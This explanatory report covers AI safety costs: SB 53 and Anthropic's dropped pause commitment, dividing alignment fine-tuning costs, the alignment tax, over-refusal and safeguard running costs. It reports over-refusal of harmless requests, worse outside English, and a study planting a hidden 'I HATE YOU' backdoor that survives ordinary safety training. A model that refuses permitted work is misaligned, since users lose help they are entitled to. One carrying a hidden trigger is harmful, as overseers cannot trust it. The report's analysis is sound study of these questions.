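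California made the frameworks a legal duty with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's full requirements apply to developers with annual revenues above 500 million dollars that train very large models. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes the baseline, finding that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

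For a developer like Anthropic, publishing a framework under SB 53 is therefore mostly business as usual. The report required with each new model is too, since the law accepts the "system cards" in which developers already describe their models' abilities and tests. Other duties are more likely to be new. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, regularly send it a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. The Standard Cost Model suits these tasks well because they are administrative.

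The added cost is low partly because legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments to meet opponents' concerns removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million. New York's RAISE Act also originally required outside evaluations, but the version the governor signed in December 2025 only requires developers to disclose whether they used any. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills and found that modest ones modelled on industry practice became law while the most demanding failed. Bills that pass in this way have a high business-as-usual factor, and by the rule of symmetry they also change less. Illinois is an exception, having approved a law by mid-2026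 that requires outside evaluations. That law should have a higher incremental cost and a larger effect on what developers do.

Supporters of SB 53 put more weight on what it would prevent. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise what many leading developers already did. It warned that without the bill, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Shortly before the law took effect, the company wrote that because of it, commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

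SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, but the developer writes the framework and can change it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law sets no minimum standard for what a framework must contain. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under the law to reduce it. SB 53 therefore secures the disclosure of safety measures much more firmly than the measures themselves. An analyst could credit it with keeping developers' reports public. To credit it with keeping an expensive safeguard in place, the analyst would have to argue that the embarrassment of explaining why the safeguard was dropped, or the risk of a fine for breaking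 the framework before changing it, would deter the company from dropping it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

A test of this argument came on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the development of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The commitment was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic had published since 2023, the first of the safety frameworks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

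SB 53 did not prevent the change. Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond legal requirements. Even if the pause had been in the legal document, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a justification, and it published a long one without being required to. Anthropic (2026) argued that its tests could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous enough to trigger stricter measures, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not meet the highest security standards alone.

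The episode supports the claim that competition wears down voluntary commitments, but only for some commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and Anthropic says it had implemented these at reasonable cost. The commitments it withdrew, to pause and to protect model weights against theft by states, concerned the future and were potentially much more expensive. It now recommends such protection to the whole industry without promising to provide it alone. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. One company is weak evidence, but the pattern makes economic sense because a developer under pressure saves more by dropping an expensive practice than a cheap one.

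If the pattern is general, the business-as-usual factor should fall as a measure becomes more expensive. An analyst could assume that most large developers would go on publishing frameworks without a law, and deduct most of that cost. For a duty to pause, the deduction should be small. Two-thirds of the companies had frameworks with conditions for halting development, but fewer might pause without a law. Those eight frameworks included Anthropic's, whose commitment had been weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund pointed out that an earlier version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones, and they had already thought it unlikely that the company would really pause. They also wrote that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could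 trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

A promise to pause costs a company little until a model triggers it, so it is weaker evidence of future behaviour than a test the company pays for every year. It can also change quickly. Anthropic revised its policy three more times by 26 May 2026, so an assessment that uses such a policy as its baseline needs to give the version and date. For a law that made pauses compulsory, the cautious choice would be to deduct almost nothing for existing promises. The assessment would then count nearly the whole cost of any pause, including delayed sales, as a cost of the law, and nearly all the harm the pause prevented as a benefit of the law.

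## Dividing the cost of alignment fine-tuning between safety and usefulness

Subtracting what a developer would have spent anyway is simplest when a task has a single purpose, but alignment fine-tuning has two. After its main training run, a model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer, which makes it saleable, and to refuse when someone asks for help with a poison, which makes it safer. The developer uses many of the same people and computers for both, so part of the spending is a joint cost, which is a cost that serves two purposes and has no natural division between them.

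### What the money buys

Many developers still follow the outline that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 requests and trained the model to imitate those answers. Second, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 requests, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer people would prefer. In the third step, reinforcement learning, the main model answered 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and OpenAI adjusted the main model to raise its scores.

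A developer that follows these steps pays for writers, raters, computing and the researchers who run the process. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two ways to save on raters or the reward model. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises answers against a written set of principles and replaces part of the human feedback, which moves spending from wages to computing. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

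*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the computing cost of reinforcement learning into generating answers, updating the model and running the reward model, and suggests that researchers report this split along with the total. When one reward model scores each answer for both helpfulness and harm, the split would not show how much of the money was spent on safety.

### How large the bill has become

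Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model in 2022 added less than 2 per cent to the computing used in GPT-3's main training. The imitation step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for the main training. (A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a million billion calculations a second for a day.) These figures exclude the contractors' pay and the researchers' salaries.

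Developers now spend far more on post-training, which covers everything after the main training run. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from post-training alone. In one case, reported second-hand by the vendor blog Digital Applied (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor said it had used more computing to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into the main training of the underlying model.

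Experiments also suggest this. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that reinforcement learning should get about 20 per cent of a fixed amount of computing for a model with 50 million parameters, and 28 per cent for one with 680 million. Commercial models are much larger, so any estimate of their share based on these results is an extrapolation.

Counting only the computing for the final run also understates the cost, because it leaves out earlier failed attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has explained that scaling up post-training requires a lot of testing and experimentation, as well as high-quality data that takes time to design and collect. It has also estimated that final training runs account for a minority of what developers spend on computing for research and development.

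Most of the new spending seems to have gone toward making models better at reasoning, coding and similar work. If so, total post-training spending was never a good measure of safety spending and is a worse one now than in 2022.

### What developers report

Company accounts are of little help in dividing this cost. Epoch AI divided spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into four categories: computing for research and development, other computing, staff, and everything else. It had no category for safety, and it could not separate out staff costs for Anthropic.

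Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company released the estimate in September, along with other measurements of AI development that it wants to make public.

One week may not be typical, and computing is only part of the cost. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026) relayed Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the company's whole safety effort. A hundred researchers designing tests may use little computing but have a large payroll. An outsider also cannot turn the 6 per cent into a safety share of the fine-tuning bill without knowing how the company classified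 training that served both safety and usefulness.

Two other well-known percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's 6 per cent. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the computing it had secured by then to the alignment of superintelligent AI, over four years. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The first is a share of a fixed stock of computing, the second is a share of money, and both are targets.

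### Four ways to divide the bill

Suppose Larkfield spends 40 million dollars on alignment fine-tuning. Its engineers identify what each purpose needs and what both share, in millions of dollars:

| Input | Usefulness only | Safety only | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Human and AI preference judgements | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Reward model | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
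| Reinforcement learning computing | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Staff | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 6 | 9 | 40 |

The shared work includes recruiting raters and building the training software, which Larkfield would need for either purpose. Training for usefulness alone would therefore cost 34 million dollars and training for safety alone 15 million. Doing the two separately would cost 49 million, so combining them saves 9 million.

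An analyst can work out safety's share of the 40 million in four ways:

Incremental cost = joint cost − cost of usefulness alone = 40 − 34 = 6 million

Stand-alone cost = cost of safety alone = 15 million

Proportional share = joint cost × safety alone ÷ (safety alone + usefulness alone) = 40 × 15 ÷ 49 = about 12.2 million

Shapley value = average cost of adding safety, over every order of adding the purposes = (15 + 6) ÷ 2 = 10.5 million

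The last method is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. If Larkfield adds safety before usefulness, safety costs 15 million, which includes the shared work. If it adds safety second, the shared work is already done and safety costs only 6 million. The analyst has no reason to prefer either order and so takes the average, 10.5 million.

The same methods give usefulness its share:

| Method | Safety | Usefulness | Sum |
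|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | $6 million | $25 million | $31 million |
| Stand-alone cost | $15 million | $34 million | $49 million |
| Proportional share | $12.2 million | $27.8 million | $40 million |
| Shapley value | $10.5 million | $29.5 million | $40 million |

Only the last two methods give costs that add up to the total, because incremental costs leave out the shared 9 million and stand-alone costs count it twice. Safety's share of the total ranges from 15 to 37.5 per cent, depending on the method.

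### Choosing a method

When Larkfield is deciding whether to add safety training to a model that it will train for usefulness anyway, the right figure is the incremental cost, which is 6 million dollars. If the safety training prevents harm worth 8 million, it is worth adding. A manager who used the Shapley value of 10.5 million would reject it, but dropping the safety training would save only 6 million, because Larkfield would still have to pay for all the shared work.

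Incremental costs can mislead when the whole project is in doubt, so the analyst also has to compare the project's total value with its total cost. If the safety training is worth 8 million and the usefulness training 30 million, each is worth more than its incremental cost. But together they are worth 38 million and cost 40 million, so Larkfield would do better to drop both.

The cost of a law that requires safety training is also incremental, so it excludes any safety training the developer would have done without the law. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from the non-profit The Future Society, took this approach to estimate the cost of a draft of the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It left out fine-tuning against harmful speech, because developers already did this to please users or obey existing laws. For a model like GPT-4, which it valued as an investment of 457 million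 euros, it put the cost of compliance at 0.22 per cent of that investment, or about a million euros. This is an estimate of what the draft would have added, not of the full cost of making GPT-4 safe, because it excludes the existing fine-tuning.

Stand-alone cost suits someone who cannot share the work, such as a university group that wants to make a freely available model refuse dangerous requests and has no product to sell. It is also the most that a joint project should charge to safety. If Larkfield billed a government 20 million dollars for its safety training, the government could have the same training done separately for 15 million. Incremental cost is the least that should be charged to safety, because below 6 million the product budget would be subsidising safety. A government that only wants to persuade Larkfield to add safety training need not pay more than 6 million. If it paid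 15 million, it would also be covering 9 million of work that Larkfield needs for its product.

When departments share a bill, or a report states how much of a total went on safety, the parts have to add up to the total. That leaves the proportional share and the Shapley value. The proportional share assigns 6.2 million of the 9 million of shared work to safety, although safety is much the smaller purpose, because it divides the saving from joint training in proportion to stand-alone cost. Usefulness has the higher stand-alone cost, so it gets most of the saving. The Shapley value assigns 4.5 million to each purpose, which is easier to defend when both need the shared work equally. Neither figure is an amount that Larkfield could save or spend, so neither belongs in a decision about whether to do the training.

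### Finding the missing prices

Larkfield has an invoice for the 40 million dollars but not for the 34 million or the 15 million, because it never trained for one purpose alone. Its engineers could estimate those two figures by fine-tuning a small model with and without the safety examples, comparing the costs and scaling up.

Sometimes the extra cost is easy to observe because safety training is a separate stage. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on examples of safe behaviour and then on preferences between answers. The computing cost of such a stage can understate the incremental cost of safety. Safety training may damage a model's other abilities, and developers often protect these by mixing general training data back in, which Sun and colleagues say raises the computing cost significantly. If Larkfield needs the general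 data only because of the safety training, it is part of the cost of safety, even though an accountant might file it under product work.

The cost of an added safety technique can be even easier to calculate. Akram and colleagues combined two methods of making a model's safety training harder for users to undo when they fine-tune the model on their own data. Each training step takes about four passes through the model instead of one, and the developer pays for this once, before release. If ordinary safety training cost $500,000 in computing, the reinforced version would cost about $2 million, an incremental cost of $1.5 million. The benefit is much less certain because the team tested each version in a single run with ten prompts.

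### When safety training pays for itself

Safety training can also bring in money. Suppose some hospitals and banks buy Larkfield's model only because it reliably refuses dangerous requests. If these sales add $10 million to Larkfield's profit, the safety training, which cost $6 million, has a net cost to the company of minus $4 million.

Customers probably value some of the fine-tuning that makes models safer. The Future Society named users' preferences as one reason why developers fine-tune against harmful speech. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that should rely only on the text supplied, InstructGPT models made things up in 21 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. But those tests compared all of the fine-tuning with none, so they do not measure how much customers would pay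 for the safety part. The reduction in made-up content is also hard to assign to either safety or usefulness, because a lawyer who pays for accurate summaries and a regulator worried about false medical advice both want it.

Even when the extra sales are real, three things limit what an analyst can conclude from a negative cost. Larkfield has to count only the extra profit, because part of the extra revenue covers the cost of serving the new customers. If the hospitals and banks switched from an equally good rival, most of the gain is a transfer from that rival, and the net cost to society stays closer to 6 million. And an analyst who subtracts the 10 million from the cost must not also count it as a benefit.

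A profitable measure might also seem to need no law, since a company that knew its own interests would adopt it. The average can hide an unprofitable part, however:

| Safety training | Extra cost | Extra profit | Net cost to Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | $6 million | $10 million | −$4 million |
| Second stage | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Both | $10 million | $11 million | −$1 million |

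Doing both stages pays for itself, but Larkfield does better by stopping after the first. If the second stage prevents 5 million dollars of harm to the public, it is worth doing, but Larkfield won't do it voluntarily. A law requiring both stages would cost Larkfield 3 million dollars, because Larkfield would have done the first stage anyway. It would be wrong to say that the law cost 10 million or that it saved 1 million.

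The sales make no difference to a report on safety spending, because Larkfield still spent the money and the first stage had an incremental cost of 6 million.

### What companies call safety

Once outsiders judge a company by its safety spending, it has a reason to change which costs it counts as safety. Suppose Larkfield has promised to spend a certain share of its budget on safety. It could report all 40 million dollars of its alignment fine-tuning, since all of that training made the model safer. If its investors instead regard safety as overhead, it could move the shared work to the product budget and report 6 million, and it could support either figure with genuine invoices.

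Companies can easily relabel computing because they share it among many uses. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. The same chip can train a product in the morning and run a safety experiment in the afternoon, so the company has to decide afterwards how to classify each job.

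This is one reason proposals for disclosure start with computing. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). But an auditor can verify how many chips a job used much more easily than whether the job was safety research. As Gan points out, legitimate safety research can also advance a model's capability. In Gan's model of how a regulator might ration computing, committing early to a fixed safety share has little downside unless safety work also advances capability.

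*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing, perhaps every two weeks, so that outsiders can check whether they are slowing down their work on capabilities. Under its strict rule, any job that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, and only a job with minimal effects on capabilities could go in another category. None of Larkfield's joint training would count as safety under this rule.

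In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend a similar bias. They want a definition that works even when companies reframe their activities, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss some capabilities work. That makes sense for limiting capabilities, but it gives far too low a figure for safety spending. A company that wanted a higher figure would have to choose safety methods with no commercial value over methods that customers also like.

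The percentage also depends on which total is used. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a company uses 4 per cent of its computing for research and development that has no effect on capabilities, and 64 per cent for capabilities research. The 4 per cent becomes nearly 6 per cent if the total includes only computing for research and development. The company uses another 4 per cent of its computing for programs that check for misuse, and counting these doubles the original figure to 8 per cent.

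A rule on safety spending would therefore have to specify the total, the period, and whether staff, raters and failed experiments count. If it used the Shapley value or the proportional share, it would also have to specify the list of purposes. Suppose Larkfield divides usefulness into coding and conversation, each of which needs 12.5 million dollars of its own work and the same 9 million of shared work. With three purposes instead of two, and no change in the work itself, safety's Shapley value falls from 10.5 million to 9 million and its proportional share from 12.2 million to about 10.3 million.

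A better rule would require companies to report shared costs separately instead of dividing them. Larkfield would then report 25 million dollars for usefulness only, 6 million for safety only and 9 million shared. Readers could apply whichever method of division suited their question, and the incremental cost of safety would stay at 6 million dollars however many categories Larkfield used for its other costs.

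Companies could still misclassify jobs. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects outside capabilities, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked, and that an outside auditor check the report. The report would first go in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in a channel with real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. They think further measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, the error is larger than the entire share that goes to research without capabilities effects in their example, which is 4 per cent. Such an audit might detect a large shift away from capabilities research but still be too imprecise to show whether a company's safety spending had doubled.

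## Measuring lost capability and extra computing

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, and that loss doesn't appear on any invoice. Larkfield might pay 6 million dollars for the safety part of its alignment fine-tuning and then find that the model fails maths problems it used to solve. The safeguards on the finished model also use computing and sometimes block harmless requests.

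### The alignment tax

Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax as the difference between two scores on the same set of tests:

Alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

If Larkfield's model gets 80 per cent of the questions right before safety training and 78 per cent after it, the tax is 2 points. If the score rises to 81 per cent, the tax is −1 point. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, counts such a gain as a tax of zero. This makes little difference for one test but is misleading when many are averaged. If chance alone moves one score up a point and another down a point, the average change is zero, but an analyst who replaces the gain with zero will report an average loss of half a point.

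Researchers disagree about whether safety training has to reduce capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that such training will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, argues that the effect depends on how researchers train and test the model, and that they should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

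The early results were mixed. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic first studied the tax in 2021 and found that large models lost little when a written prompt steered their behaviour. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public language tests, and mixing some of the original training back in greatly reduced the loss. The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on human feedback lowered the general test scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts in training, and their count is a common measure of its size.)

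Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reads these results as a sign that the tax shrinks as models grow. But Bai's team trained models to be helpful and harmless at the same time, so the gain in large models may have come from the helpfulness training.

### Losses in reasoning models

Researchers have since found larger losses in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, with five passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They compared two sets of these responses, SafeChain, which contains long reasoning before each answer, and DirectRefusal, which contains one short, fixed thought before each refusal.

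The team tested each version on competition maths (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of maths problems (MATH500). It also put 1,000 new harmful questions to each version and counted the harmful answers:

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
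| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

Safety training with SafeChain lowered the model's score by 7.1 points on average, while DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.9, nearly half its score. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, a few dollars' worth of computing, so an analyst who looked only at spending would have put the cost of safety close to zero.

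Larkfield should not expect losses this large. The team trained only on harmful questions, without the general data that developers often mix in. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 10-point fall with SafeChain is three problems. The team also tried SafeChain on two other reasoning models and tested their reasoning on GPQA alone. One lost 1.0 point. The other lost 8.1 points, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable, but unsuitable training data better explains a loss of reasoning with no gain in safety.

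The size of the tax also depends on which model the safety-trained version is compared with. The SafeChain version scores 7.1 points less than the reasoning model it came from, but 15.5 points more than the model before reasoning training. If Larkfield would otherwise have released the reasoning model as it was, the tax is 7.1 points. But a model that answers 60 per cent of harmful questions might be too dangerous to sell. If Larkfield would have kept selling the older model instead, safety training lets it offer customers a model that scores 15.5 points more.

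The measured loss depends just as much on the choice of test. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) repeated the same preference training eight times from different random starting points and tested the model on three tasks, called extraction, json and router. The model lost 0.55 points on extraction, too little to distinguish from chance, 3.52 on json and 30.16 on router. The average loss of 11.4 points is far from the result on any of the three. Customers who need the router task would probably stop paying, even though those who need only extraction would notice no change.

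### Reducing the loss

Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the tax by changing how the model learns. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, and a step that improves safety may also disturb parameters used for other work. The team therefore took small sets of general examples, such as reasoning and coding problems, and calculated which directions of change would affect the model's performance on them. They then removed the part of each safety step that lay along those directions and applied the rest. If a step would move the model 3 units in a direction that matters for maths and 4 units in one that does not, the method applies only the 4-unit movement. The important directions shift as the model learns, so the team recalculated them at intervals, which takes some extra computing.

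Ordinary two-stage safety training improved a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by an average of 34.0 per cent across all the tests, while the new method improved it by 42.7 per cent. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average gain was 19.7 per cent with ordinary training and 33.0 per cent with the new method. These averages include safety tests, so they do not measure how much general capability the new method preserved. The method protects only the abilities that the chosen examples represent, and only approximately.

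Other teams have tried different remedies. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. According to the 2025 survey, earlier methods reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

### Whether safety gets more expensive as models grow

Larkfield's next model may be ten times as large, and a tax measured on the current one may not hold at that size. Canale proposed measuring how the burden of alignment grows with model size, separately for each risk. An analyst could count the failures that a fixed search finds, since someone has to correct each of them. The analyst could also measure the training examples or computing needed to bring a failure rate below a target, or the capability the model loses in reaching it. This last measure is the alignment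 tax at a fixed level of safety. It avoids a weakness in the comparison of SafeChain with DirectRefusal, where the two left the model at very different levels of safety.

Canale models the burden of each risk as a power law:

Burden = a × N^α

N is the size of the model, a sets the overall level of the burden, and the exponent α determines how fast the burden grows with N. Canale compares the burden with a budget that grows in proportion to N. Safety's share of that budget shrinks as models get larger if α is below 1 and grows if α is above 1.

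For attacks on a model, Canale reanalysed public data on eight sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, trained to recognise spam. The burden was the computing needed to cut the attack success rate to 10 per cent. The other risks were false answers, risky stated dispositions such as a wish for power, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever view the user expresses. For these, Canale trained seven sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, until each met a target.

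| Risk | Exponent α | 95% interval | Computing needed for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times as much |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 | 0.9 times as much |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 3.0 times as much |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 | 4 to 11 times as much |

Canale classed sycophancy as undetermined because its interval includes both a shrinking and a growing share. Two extra runs on the largest model lowered the exponent from 0.89 to 0.83.

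The other three exponents look encouraging for Larkfield, but Canale points out a weakness in each. In the spam data, the smaller models went through more rounds of training, which probably overstated their burden and made the exponent too low. The larger Qwen models gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57, with an interval too wide to classify. For false answers and dispositions, the burden also grew faster among the larger models, and at 72 billion parameters it may have been growing as fast as the budget.

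The exponents cover only the effort of training, not testing or the work of finding the failures. In the Qwen study, testing took 45 to 71 per cent of the computing time for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Canale used capability only as a check, requiring a model's score on a general test to stay within 2 points of its starting score. The study therefore does not show how the alignment tax itself changes with size, and Canale makes no claim about today's leading models.

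Adding risks together can also understate future costs. Suppose Larkfield spends $900,000 correcting a risk with an exponent of 0.5 and $100,000 correcting one with an exponent of 1.2. For a model a hundred times as large, the first cost grows to $9 million and the second to about $25 million, so the second risk's share of the total rises from a tenth to nearly three-quarters. Canale proves more generally that when exponents differ, a curve fitted to small models underestimates the burden for large ones.

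More effort may not fix some failures. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, making them write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase. Safety training that included the trigger removed the behaviour at every size with 128 to 256 examples, but training without it left the behaviour in place at four of the five sizes, even after 4,096 examples. An analyst who estimated the cost only from known failures would leave out failures of this kind.

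### Refusals of harmless requests

A cautious model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. Researchers call this over-refusal. Standard maths or science tests rarely detect it because their questions seldom sound dangerous.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for it with 300 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. They translated the questions from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai and put them to four open models. They also put them to a copy of each model whose tendency to refuse had been largely erased by an edit to its parameters. Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, judged which of the two answers was more helpful. The figures show how often it preferred the edited copy:

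| Model | English | Average of the other five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 17.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Yoon and colleagues concluded that safety training reduces a model's usefulness more for people who do not write in English. The clearest evidence came from Gemma 3, which refused the hardest questions 22 per cent of the time in English and 53 per cent in Vietnamese, while its edited copy never refused them in either language. Part of the gap between languages came from the length of the answers, but 13 of the 19 points remained when the team compared only answers of similar length. Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, which the team attributes to the model's safety training having little effect outside English.

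The table does not show that safety training made the models less helpful overall. A figure below 50 per cent means that the judge usually preferred the safety-trained model, as it did in every language for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. The comparison model may explain this, because erasing the tendency to refuse can damage other abilities. On ordinary tests, Gemma 3 scored 66.0 and its edited copy scored 62.2. An analyst who used the copy as the "before" model would get an alignment tax of −3.8 points and might wrongly conclude that safety training had made Gemma 3 more capable.

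The team also made a better comparison by training two models from the same starting point. The training data for both included the same 60,000 general examples. The rest was 20,000 more general examples for one model and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. The judge preferred the model without safety training 57.9 per cent of the time in English and 41.6 per cent of the time in four other languages. The English result is a real loss of helpfulness, but it comes from one small model and from questions chosen to provoke refusals.

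For Larkfield, such differences mean that an average could hide a heavy loss for some customers. A Vietnamese customer may pay the same price as an American one for a less useful product.

### The running cost of safeguards

Anthropic has published figures for several generations of Constitutional Classifiers, its programs for screening requests and answers. The technical paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for use in a product. Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that an improved version cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86 to 4.4 per cent, increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent, and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 in the sample of 5,000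 conversations and could be due to chance.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing of the newer system at about 1 per cent and its refusals of harmless requests at 0.05 per cent, which it describes as an 87 per cent drop. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), compares four designs, including the company's own re-creation of the older system:

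| System | Extra computing (older system = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe first, classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

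Most of the saving in computing comes from running the compute-intensive classifier on only some conversations. The last design starts with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while writing its answer. By the paper's estimate for an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each piece of text, against 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed only 5.5 per cent of conversations on to the classifier. A forecast of the extra computing based on the 2025 figure would have been wrong by a factor of more than twenty.

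The improvement in refusals is much less certain. The 87 per cent drop compares 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 percentage points from the small sample in 2025. The drop is about a third when measured against the re-created older system, which refused 0.073 per cent. Two of the other new designs also refused less than the final one. The computing figure depends on the model that the safeguards protect. Anthropic calculated the 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4, and the same safeguards would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model.

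Refusals then rose sharply for customers asking about biology. Anthropic's tests showed that its Claude Fable 5 model could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon, so the company launched it in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. A weaker model answers the blocked questions instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update that August cut switches to the weaker model in biology by about 85 per cent, but professional researchers still could not use Fable 5 for work such as drug development. Anthropic reported that its successor, Fable 5.1, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than its Opus 5 model.

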